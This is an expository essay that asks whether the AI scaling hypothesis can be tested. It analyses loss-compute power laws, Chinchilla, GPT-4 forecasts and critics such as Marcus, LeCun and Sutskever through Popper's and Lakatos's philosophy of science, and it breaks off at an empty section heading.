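# Can the Scaling Hypothesis Be Tested? What Each Version Predicts and What Would Refute It

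## What the scaling hypothesis claims and what it takes to test it

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that AI systems become more capable when developers use the same general methods with more computation, more data and larger models. Some advocates expect this process to lead all the way to general intelligence. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, trace the idea to two observations. The first, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton named the "bitter lesson", is that programs built around human knowledge did well for a while in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, but general learning and search methods that used more computing power later outperformed them. The second is that the basic algorithms for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, when large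 datasets and graphics processors arrived.

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) takes its main evidence from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could pick up a new task from a few written examples. Branwen took this as a sign that size alone would produce abilities that researchers had expected to need special designs.

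### Loss, compute and power laws

The first stage of training a language model is *pretraining*. The model starts with random parameters and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. After each batch, a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the next predictions slightly. *Loss* measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Researchers measure it on text held out from training so that memorising does not help. *Compute* is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

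A *power law* is a relation of the form y = a × x^k. The area of a square follows one, with k = 2, as a function of its side. For loss as a function of compute, k is negative and small. Branwen used this fit for models of GPT-3's kind:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here L is loss and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3, which took 3,640 of these units, and 1.24 for a model with a thousand times as much compute. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, the typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from about 18 per cent to about 29 per cent. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same number, roughly 0.9, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Halving the loss on this curve would take nearly two million times the compute.

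Under a plain power law, loss also falls towards zero as compute grows, but no model could predict real text perfectly. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and cites Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits for English. The plain power law can therefore hold only over some range of compute, unless it includes a constant for the part of the text that no model could predict.

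All of this concerns training. *Inference compute* is the compute a finished model uses when it answers. If one user asks the thousand-times-larger model for a 200-token reply and another has it write 20,000 tokens of working before it replies, the second request uses roughly a hundred times as much inference compute, but C and the loss stay the same. Anyone who claims that "more compute" helps has to state which kind they mean.

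### Four claims under one name

People who argue about the scaling hypothesis may be arguing about any of the claims below.

| Version | The claim | What it forbids | What someone must add before it forbids anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss keeps falling with compute along a power law. | A curve that flattens or leaves the fitted line. | An exponent or at least a shape, a margin of error, a range of compute, and the training conditions. |
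| Capability | More scale reliably improves performance on useful tasks. | A useful task on which larger models do no better, or do worse. | A list of tasks, a way of scoring them, and how many exceptions "reliably" tolerates. |
| Emergence | Ever more sophisticated abilities will appear with scale. | Nothing definite as it stands. | A named ability, a test for it, and the scale by which it should appear. |
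| General-AI | Scaling present methods reaches general AI. | With a budget: general AI still missing when the compute is spent or the date has passed. Without one: nothing. | A compute budget or a date, a definition of general AI, and a limit on what counts as "present methods". |

Testing even the loss version requires specifying whether it includes a range for the exponent. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin would count it refuted if loss stopped falling as compute grew, and they also put the size of the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35 (0.07 to 0.35 for the early experiments on tasks such as vision and speech). The exponent Branwen gives for GPT-3's fitted curve, 0.048, lies outside both ranges. The curve therefore counts against the hypothesis if the range is part of the claim, but not if the claim covers only the curve's shape.

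An argument that Branwen calls the pretraining thesis connects the loss version to the emergence version. Early in training, a model learns which letters are common, and this alone cuts its error from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning spelling and associations between words brings it below 3. Later improvements are far smaller and depend on harder things. A model that always follows "Janelle" with "she" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses the pronoun at random. Still harder predictions depend on knowing whether a character in a story is alive, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer. The thesis holds that a model would have to learn what people know to predict such text as well as they do.

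Branwen admits that he had never found the thesis convincing before GPT-3. The thesis is that if loss gets low enough, understanding must be there. It leaves open whether enough text exists, whether the necessary scale is a hundred orders of magnitude away, and in what order abilities arrive. Branwen calculates a loss of 1.24 for a hypothetical successor to GPT-3, but says he doesn't know what such a model would be able to do.

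Writers also use the words "weak" and "strong" for different claims. In Branwen's essay, the weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind, is that general intelligence requires researchers to find the right algorithms piece by piece, as if rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module, although each piece can then grow. His strong hypothesis is that one scalable architecture is enough. As developers train ever larger networks of that kind, more sophisticated behaviour emerges because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He describes OpenAI as betting on the strong hypothesis.

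Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "weak" for the power law in loss and "strong" for the claim that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. A smooth loss curve is direct evidence for their weak hypothesis but very little evidence about Branwen's, which concerns how much invention remains. A researcher at DeepMind could have accepted every published loss curve and still thought that memory or planning needed an undiscovered algorithm. The two strong forms are more alike, but only Rushing and Gomez-Lavin include unpredictability in the definition, and only Branwen includes the sufficiency of a single architecture. Engineers of large computer systems use "strong scaling" and "weak scaling" in a third sense, to describe how running time changes as they add machines. The names in the table avoid these conflicting meanings.

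### Prohibitions and risky predictions

The usual standard for testability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls comparing Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychology of Alfred Adler in Vienna in 1919. Adler explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, which could lead one man to drown a child to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and another to risk his life saving a child to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. The theory seemed to Popper able to explain any human act, and he came to see this as a weakness. Einstein's theory implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly displaced, which astronomers could check by photographing them during an eclipse. The theory would have been wrong if the photographs had shown no shift.

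Popper concluded that a scientific theory forbids certain observations, and the more it forbids the better. It must be *falsifiable*, meaning that some conceivable observation would refute it. A confirmation counts only if it follows from a *risky prediction*, one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail. Branwen's forecast of 1.24 is risky in this sense. It rules out a loss that stays at 1.6, which was a plausible outcome at the time. Before GPT-3, Branwen himself had suspected from the results of other large models that the curves were already starting to bend. The bare claim that a bigger model will have a lower loss rules out much less. Popper allowed for degrees of testability, so this claim can be less testable than the forecast and still be falsifiable.

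The general-AI version raises a different problem, which is its logical form. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; German original 1934), Popper distinguishes universal statements from strictly existential ones. "All ravens are black" is universal, and a single white raven refutes it. "There are white ravens" is existential. One white raven would verify it, but no number of black ones can refute it, because nobody can search all of space and time. The claim "there exists a scale at which a network of this kind proves theorems as well as a professional mathematician" is also existential. A model that did so would verify it, but a model that failed would show only that the required scale, if it exists, is larger.

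Popper thought such statements could still be useful to science. Chemists looked in vain for the element with atomic number 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr's theory of the atom allowed him to deduce several of its properties in advance. The statement "there is an element 72" added to what observers could check once it was joined to a theory that specified what to look for. A scaling claim can gain content similarly if its advocate names the ability, the test and a limit. The advocate could claim, for example, that a model will prove theorems at a professional level by a thousand times GPT-3's compute, which is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The search then ends at that limit, though if a model there fails, the advocate can still reply that it was trained badly.

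### Auxiliary assumptions

That reply is an instance of the Duhem-Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) rejected the belief that each meaningful statement can be translated, on its own, into terms for immediate experience. A hypothesis H therefore rarely yields a prediction O without auxiliary assumptions A1, A2 and so on. If O fails to occur, either H or at least one of the assumptions is false, and logic alone does not identify which.

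Suppose a laboratory trains a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute and gets a loss of 1.5, where the formula predicted 1.24. The prediction assumed that the power law holds, but also that the laboratory had enough fresh text, training settings suited to the larger model, software without serious faults, and test text that resembled the training text. The loss alone therefore can't settle a dispute between an advocate of scaling who blames the data and a critic who blames the law.

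Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction is sometimes correct. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gives the example of William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5. Prout's followers said that the samples must be impure, but after decades of better purification this looked like an excuse. Early in the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school found that two pure elements can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still be separable by physical means. The chlorine had been a mixture of such elements, and the false assumption was that chemical methods could purify it.

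Popper knew that a theory's admirers can always save it by adding an assumption after the fact, but he held that doing so lowers its scientific status. He gave astrologers and the later followers of Marx as examples. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, thought this rule was too strict to describe good science. When Newton's theory appeared, it could not properly explain the motion of the moon, yet it would have been unwise to drop it.

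### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos therefore proposed to judge a series of theories over time, which he called a *research programme*. Its *hard core* is the set of claims its supporters refuse to give up, and its *protective belt* is the set of auxiliary assumptions they adjust when a prediction fails. In his imaginary example, a planet strays from the orbit predicted by Newton's laws. The astronomers keep the laws and suppose that a small unseen planet is pulling on it. They build a larger telescope, and when they find nothing, they suppose that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet and send a satellite to detect the cloud. Each new assumption gives them a new prediction to check.

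The programme is *progressive* if its repairs keep predicting novel facts and at least some of these predictions are confirmed. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos defines a novel fact as one that the rival theory makes improbable or forbids. His example in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) is the return of Halley's comet, which Edmond Halley calculated from Newton's theory decades in advance. A programme is *degenerating* if its supporters only devise explanations for facts they already have.

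For scaling, the hard core might be that general methods keep improving as compute grows, and the belt would hold assumptions about data, training settings and the scoring of tests. The laboratory with the loss of 1.5 might say its model had too many parameters for the amount of text it read. This repair is progressive if the laboratory then predicts that a smaller model, trained on more text with the same compute, will reach a stated lower loss, and the new model reaches it. The laboratory can make such a prediction because, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report, researchers at DeepMind have fitted laws for dividing a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. The programme is degenerating if the laboratory trains nothing to check its explanation and finds a different one for its next disappointing run.

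Lakatos's method is slower than Popper's. A young programme may need decades before its predictions start to succeed, a losing one can recover, and in his view no refutation counts until a better theory exists. He thought a researcher could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to turn it round, provided the record stayed public. By this standard, an advocate who misses a forecast about scale can make another, as long as the missed one stays on the record.

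## The view that scaling made risky predictions and passed

Some researchers think the hypothesis has already passed a severe test. In their account, a curve fitted to small models predicted a specific loss for larger models that nobody had yet built. Many informed people expected the curve to bend before that scale, but the large models' losses matched the prediction. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop held after GPT-3, records one participant's remark that the growth of abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics".

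### The line that GPT-3 had to meet

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the curve in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, with exponents of 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050, provided that nothing else was holding the model back. The law for compute was:

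L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here C is in petaflop/s-days and L is in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The team saw no bend at the upper end of its data but wrote that loss must flatten before reaching zero.

In early 2020 there were reasons to expect the scaling trend to bend soon. Branwen suspected it would because of Turing-NLG, MegatronLM, T5 and similar models, and he thought that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. Other researchers had made the same argument in print, noting that doubling model size between two recent record-holders had gained only 1.5 per cent on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. They concluded that further growth by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, quoted this conclusion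 in order to answer it.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and plots their loss against compute along with that of six much smaller models. The plot extended the earlier trend by two orders of magnitude and showed "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law". On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored 76 per cent without being shown examples, 8 points above the previous record. The paper credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting beforehand that a giant model would keep improving, and with using the scaling laws to help decide how large to make the model and its training data.

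The formula gives a loss of about 2.2 nats at a hundredth of GPT-3's compute and 1.76 at GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days. If loss had stopped falling where the earlier data ended, GPT-3 would have come out near 2.2. The result is therefore strong evidence against a plateau. It is weaker evidence against a gentle bend, because nobody had stated in advance how large a departure from the formula would count as a failure.

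### Branwen's calculation and its units

Branwen's curve, L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), is a slightly different fit to the same trend. It gives a loss of 1.73 at GPT-3's compute. Branwen allowed for a successor with 100 to 1,000 times that compute, for which the curve gives losses of 1.39 to 1.24. The 1.73 comes from the fitted line, so it adds no evidence that GPT-3 reached that loss, which is instead shown by the plot in Brown and colleagues' paper.

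Branwen then compared GPT-3 with GPT-2 and concluded that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in nats. He calculated the 3.3 from GPT-2's *perplexity* of about 10, which means that predicting the next token was about as hard as guessing among 10 equally likely options. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and he used base 2, which gives bits (log2(10) is 3.32). Kaplan and colleagues define their loss in nats, and Brown and colleagues present GPT-3 as a continuation of that trend. If 1.73 were in bits, it would equal 1.20 nats, and GPT-3 would have landed far below the trend line instead of on it.

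GPT-2's loss is ln(10), or 2.30 nats. Kaplan and colleagues' law for model size gives the same loss for 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-2's size. Loss therefore fell by about a quarter, not a half, from 2.30 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3.

The correction strengthens Branwen's argument. He asked what a further cut of 30 per cent would bring, if a cut of 50 per cent had brought GPT-3's new abilities. In matching units, the cut that brought those surprising abilities was 25 per cent, and his curve projected a further cut of 28 per cent, which is slightly larger.

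Branwen's estimate of the distance to human performance is much weaker. He guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a human's, which would put the human level near 0.86 nats and mean that reaching it would require about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. He called this extrapolation irresponsible. He had found no human score on the relevant text, and relied partly on a figure for LAMBADA that OpenAI had given without a source.

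He made no comparable forecast about abilities, and he knew of nobody who could say what a larger model would learn or who had made a quantitative prediction that GPT-3's gains would arrive where they did. In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher had publicly predicted which abilities models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have. The successful prediction was therefore about loss, and it is a separate question whether a lower loss can be used to predict which abilities a model will have.

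### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a bolder extrapolation. OpenAI fitted the curve L = aC^b + c to models trained by the same method with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constant c is the *irreducible loss*, the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from the run. The test text was OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data.

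Small errors in a fitted curve grow when the forecast spans four orders of magnitude. On a plain power law, mistaking an exponent of 0.050 for 0.045 shifts the forecast by about 2 per cent over a hundredfold increase in compute and by nearly 5 per cent over a ten-thousandfold increase. OpenAI reports that its fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", and its plot shows GPT-4 on the curve. But it gives no figure for the error, and outsiders cannot calculate one because the company withheld GPT-4's compute, size and data, and nobody else has the code used as the test set.

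A wrong forecast might not have counted against the scaling law, because OpenAI wrote that power laws hold for "properly-trained" models. It presented the forecast as a check on its training system, and if GPT-4's loss had come out 10 per cent too high, its engineers would presumably have searched the run for faults before doubting the law. In Quine's terms, they were testing the auxiliary assumptions and taking the law for granted. The accurate forecast still supports both the assumptions and the law, because a false law would have been unlikely to give the right answer so far from the data. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, but reported that certain other abilities remained hard to predict.

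### The rule that Chinchilla overturned

One of the 2020 predictions, about how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text, failed. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so with compute fixed, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues predicted that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the amount of text only as C^0.27. With a thousand times as much compute, the best model would then be about 155 times as large but trained on only about 6.5 times as much text.

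OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, which read 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 for each parameter. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, had a similar ratio. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, plots loss against model size for several test sets. The smaller models, from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, lie close to a straight line, but Gopher "noticeably deviates". The researchers suggested that Gopher had seen too little text or that the power law itself was breaking down at this scale. Gopher was close to the line on one test set, PG-19, but far off it on a set of summaries.

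This was the most serious challenge to the loss version. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tested the explanation that would leave the scaling law intact. They trained over 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. With a thousand times more compute, each should increase about 32-fold. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as Gopher but four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

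The repair was progressive in Lakatos's sense. Kaplan and colleagues' rule implied that a model a quarter of Gopher's size should do worse on the same compute, so it ruled out the new result. Hoffmann and colleagues' finding is usually summarized as 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, GPT-3's compute would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text.

Later researchers have offered two compatible explanations for why the 2020 rule was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to the team's extrapolation from early training, before its models had converged, which favoured large models and short runs. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced the disagreement between the two laws to experiments at small scale.

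Small models can mislead partly because their size depends heavily on which parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the *embeddings*, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because this gave a cleaner trend. By their formulas, a model with two layers of width 128 has about 6.4 million entries in that table and about 0.4 million parameters in the rest of the network. In a model of GPT-2's shape, with 48 layers of width 1,600, the table adds only about 5 per cent. Any slope fitted across the whole range therefore depends on whether the embeddings are counted.

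### Law, fitted constant or auxiliary assumption

Hoffmann and colleagues refuted a fitted constant, the 0.73 in the rule for model size. They also refuted an auxiliary assumption behind the 2020 compute law, that models sized by this rule made the best use of their compute. Because those models did not, the true line was lower than the published one, and the law underestimated what a given amount of compute could achieve.

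A critic can fairly object that Kaplan and colleagues stated the rule in their abstract as a main finding, and that laboratories spent a great deal of money on it. The loss version would now be false if it had included the rule. The separate claim that loss falls smoothly with compute survived.

The trend survived partly because loss responds so weakly to compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the new rule is equivalent to using 1.75 times the compute at GPT-2's scale and 4 times at the scale of PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion parameters. With an exponent of 0.05, four times the compute lowers loss by only about 7 per cent. A laboratory could therefore waste three quarters of its compute and still see a curve that looked nearly straight. This makes the GPT-3 result a weaker test, because a nearly straight line can't rule out even a mistake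 that large.

The shape of the law also changed, which was a deeper revision. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published exponents and finds that nearly all studies report about 0.05 when they fit a plain power law. Hoffmann and colleagues' law includes a floor, and the part of the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of about 0.154. The two figures are compatible over a limited range. For example, when a third of the loss lies above the floor, an exponent of 0.154 for that third is equivalent to about 0.051 for the whole loss. Only the higher figure lies within the range of 0.1 to 0.35 that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin gave, so whether language models fall outside their version of the hypothesis depends on whether one subtracts a floor first.

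The plain power law and the version with a floor predict different losses for larger models. Suppose that GPT-3 had a loss of 1.73 and that the curve there had Branwen's slope of 0.048. If the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with an exponent of 0.154, the floor must be near 1.19, and a thousand times the compute gives a loss of about 1.38 instead of the plain law's 1.24. The plain law predicts roughly the same 1.38 at only a hundred times the compute. This is only an illustration, since the exponent comes from different training text, but it shows that the two forecasts are far enough apart to test.

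Evidence from smaller models favours a curve with a floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to the smaller members of Pythia, a public family of language models, and compared their forecasts for the larger ones. The plain power law underestimated the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats. On LAMBADA, a curve with a third parameter cut the average error on the larger models from 22 to 6 per cent for standard Pythia, and from 22 to 10 per cent for the version trained on text with duplicates removed.

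Adding a floor makes the loss version harder to test. A plain power law rules out flattening, but if the floor is adjustable, an advocate who sees a curve level off can say that it is close to the floor. The claim stays testable only if the advocate fixes the floor from small models before the large run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Even the constants that researchers now treat as standard are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' fit from partly reconstructed data, disputes the confidence intervals they reported.

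### How far the recent tests reach

Researchers have continued to test loss forecasts on runs excluded from the fit. The most exact published test comes from particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle jets, the sprays of debris from high-energy collisions, using runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP. It then forecast the loss of five later models with up to 113 times as much compute. The largest error was 0.66 per cent and the average was 0.26 per cent. The GPT-4 report left out such figures. However, the data were a billion simulated or recorded jets, and a law that works for jets may not hold for text.

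*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to language models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with up to 600 million. The typical error was about 8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on the models in the fit. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again found approximate power laws in ordinary language models over the budgets it tested. *Skaling* (2026) compares a new loss law with Hoffmann and colleagues' law and one other on held-out runs of up to 25 billion parameters and 453 billion tokens. If the largest model was also trained on the most text, its training used about 7 × 10^22 FLOP.

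That is the highest compute in this group of studies, and it is less than a quarter of what GPT-3 used in 2020. Branwen's 1.24 is for a model with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 4,000 times the highest compute in these studies. Laboratories have trained far larger models than GPT-3 since then, but they do not publish the loss curves. The recent work therefore makes the forecasts more precise without extending them into the range where the plain law and the floor would differ most clearly. It also gives reasons to be careful about long extrapolations. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that the promise of predictable performance at large scale "proved difficult to keep", and cites a 2025 survey that found published scaling estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable.

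### Branwen's forecasts of 2022

The numerical predictions in this case are about loss. The best public record of its wider claims is *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a post Branwen wrote in May 2022, on the second anniversary of GPT-3. He declared that the curves had not bent and made predictions for the next two years. He later graded his predictions in bracketed notes, some dated 2025.

| Forecast in 2022 | Branwen's later mark |
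|---|---|
| The big technology companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models. | Wrong, and the most important error. |
| The largest vision models will resist adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool them) without special methods. | Not yet proven; researchers abandoned the work. |
| Models that train continuously will learn new things without losing old ones. | Strongly supported by research, but not yet used in practice. |
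| Neural networks will take over tabular data, such as spreadsheets, from older methods. | Largely true, though specialists in the older methods deny it. |
| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's model for many kinds of task, "may or may not" generalise remarkably. | Unknown; Google redirected the researchers to its Gemini models. |
| Simpler networks may replace attention, the mechanism at the centre of current language models. | Still plausible, but inferior so far and not used in practice. |
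| No dense model will have more parameters than PaLM. | No mark. |

The forecast Branwen calls his most important error provides little evidence about scaling, because it concerned what companies would dare to do. ChatGPT's popularity pushed them into releasing their models, and he excuses the error by saying that nobody could have foreseen such a shock. His forecast about adversarial examples does bear on the hypothesis, because he predicted that size alone would fix them. He attributes the lack of proof partly to a shift of attention to smaller models, so the forecast remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

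The entry on Gato's successor could not have failed, because it allowed for both outcomes. Several other entries also have no threshold. The grade of "largely true" for tabular data depends on which specialists one asks, and Branwen graded his own forecasts. He does deserve credit for leaving the wrong forecasts in place beside the grades, because Lakatos asked anyone who stays with a programme to keep such a public record.

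The forecast about PaLM is the easiest to state as a prohibition. A dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, with more than 540 billion parameters would refute it. Branwen derived the forecast from Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, reasoning that laboratories that had been building models too large for their data would stop making them larger and train them on more text instead. Outsiders could not check the forecast against GPT-4 because OpenAI did not publish that model's size.

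## The view that scaling has been tested and has fallen short

The best-known critics of scaling mostly question how much a low loss matters and whether size explains recent progress, rather than disputing the loss curves. Since they criticize different versions of the hypothesis, evidence that supports one critic may not support another.

### Whether loss measures the right thing

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first objected to the measure of progress. Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predict words. Marcus, rejecting Branwen's pretraining thesis, denied that this amounts to the "deep comprehension true AI would require". He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice.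 GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. The example shows that a fluent model can lack ordinary knowledge, but not whether a model with a lower loss would make the same mistake.

Marcus also argued that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding. He compared them to Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which arguably began to slow after several decades. This is a fair warning against treating scaling laws as laws of physics, but Marcus did not say at what scale they would stop holding, so no result could count against his argument.

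His third objection is easier to test. He wrote that scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense in models larger than GPT-3, and cited a Google paper in which larger models of GPT-3's kind became more fluent but no more trustworthy. This challenges the capability version, and whether it holds depends on the particular tasks.

Marcus wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, as algebra does. He cited a 2021 contest to build a player for NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1. The result is evidence about the methods as they stood in 2021, but it is weak evidence about scale because nobody ran the losing networks at larger sizes to see whether the gap closed.

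### General AI has not arrived

Three years later, Marcus (2025) disputed the general-AI version of the hypothesis in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, writing that investors had put in about half a trillion dollars on the premise that more data and more chips would be enough for general intelligence, and that "pure scaling has not worked". He cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said in November 2024 that current models were hitting the same ceiling, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had said that scaling laws were not physical laws.

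General AI had not arrived by February 2025, but an advocate who expected it only with a thousand times more compute would have predicted that too. Its absence refutes only predictions that set a limit on the time or compute needed. Elon Musk came close to setting one in 2024, when he said that an AI smarter than any single human would probably exist around the end of 2025.

Marcus's most concrete evidence was Grok 3, from Musk's company xAI. Musk said that it had 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Marcus found that it invented an earthquake in Billings, Montana, and could not label the basic parts of a bicycle. The extra compute had not made the model reliable, which is a serious problem for anyone who had promised reliability. But Marcus reported no comparison of the two models on the same tasks, so these errors do not show whether Grok 3 was better than Grok 2. On Branwen's curve, 15 times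 the compute lowers the loss by only about 12 per cent, so the loss version did not imply that such mistakes would disappear.

He conceded that letting a model use more inference compute on an answer would help for a while, at least on some problems. He expected the gains to concentrate in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate huge amounts of training data with checkable answers. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a feature on scaling's critics, credits training on automatically checked tasks with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, and adds that models still struggle with open-ended situations where no move is clearly right. This partly supports his prediction, though computer use is a broader field than the two he named.

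By 2026 Marcus was claiming that the industry's leaders had come round to his view. His *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes OpenAI's chief executive betting that someone would find a new architecture as superior to the transformer, the design behind current language models, as the transformer was to the networks before it. Marcus concluded that scaling "would not lead to AGI — and it hasn't". Altman's remark is weaker than the headline. He said that a much better design probably exists, which is compatible with the present design also reaching AGI at greater cost. Marcus also listed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who no longer supported the scaling view. But the publication *Transformer* quotes Hassabis as saying that existing techniques might scale up to general AI "with some innovation", and as putting the chance that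 one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50 per cent.

Marcus has also accused advocates of shifting between bold and modest claims, though his own summaries vary a little too. He told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not reach general AI, but the essay also suggested that returns might already be diminishing, a separate claim that could be refuted much sooner.

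### What LeCun and Sutskever think is missing

Yann LeCun ridiculed Marcus's "wall" in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Before leaving Meta in 2025 he said, according to Transformer, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He disputes the general-AI version of the hypothesis, in particular the idea that present methods are enough. He can accept every published loss curve and benchmark gain without contradicting himself.

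LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the raw data, whereas a JEPA model compresses its input into an abstract summary that leaves out unimportant detail and makes its predictions about that summary. LeCun wants to pair it with a second system that acts, observes the consequences and learns from them. A robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version, has moved previously unseen objects on command.

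The dispute is partly about whether a text predictor can build such a model of the world anyway, and Transformer describes experiments with conflicting results. Researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. Another team trained transformers to give nearly flawless driving directions in New York City, then found that their internal map contained impossible routes. The second result is more damaging to the pretraining thesis because the transformers made almost perfect predictions without understanding the city's layout.

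LeCun's side still sees a role for scale. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds general-purpose world models, disagrees with the language-model companies about what to scale. He described these models to the publication Transformer as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which will need far more data to make the leap that GPT-3 made.

Ilya Sutskever's criticism carries weight because he co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divided the field's history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, all plus or minus a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes an earlier remark to Reuters in which he put the age of scaling in the 2010s, but concludes that it is premature to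 declare the death of model scaling.

Sutskever later corrected the many readers who took the interview to mean that scaling had stopped working, according to The Decoder (2025). He expects present methods to keep improving without stalling, but thinks that "something important" will still be missing. He therefore accepts the loss version and much of the capability version, but rejects the claim that these methods will reach general AI. He wants models that learn as efficiently as people do. He told Patel that he had ideas about how to achieve this but that people could no longer discuss such ideas freely, so nobody outside his company can design a test for what is missing.

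LeCun, Sutskever and Hooker have each founded a company on the expectation that another approach will do better than bigger language models. The laboratories that defend scaling have at least as much money depending on the success of bigger models.

### The AAAI survey

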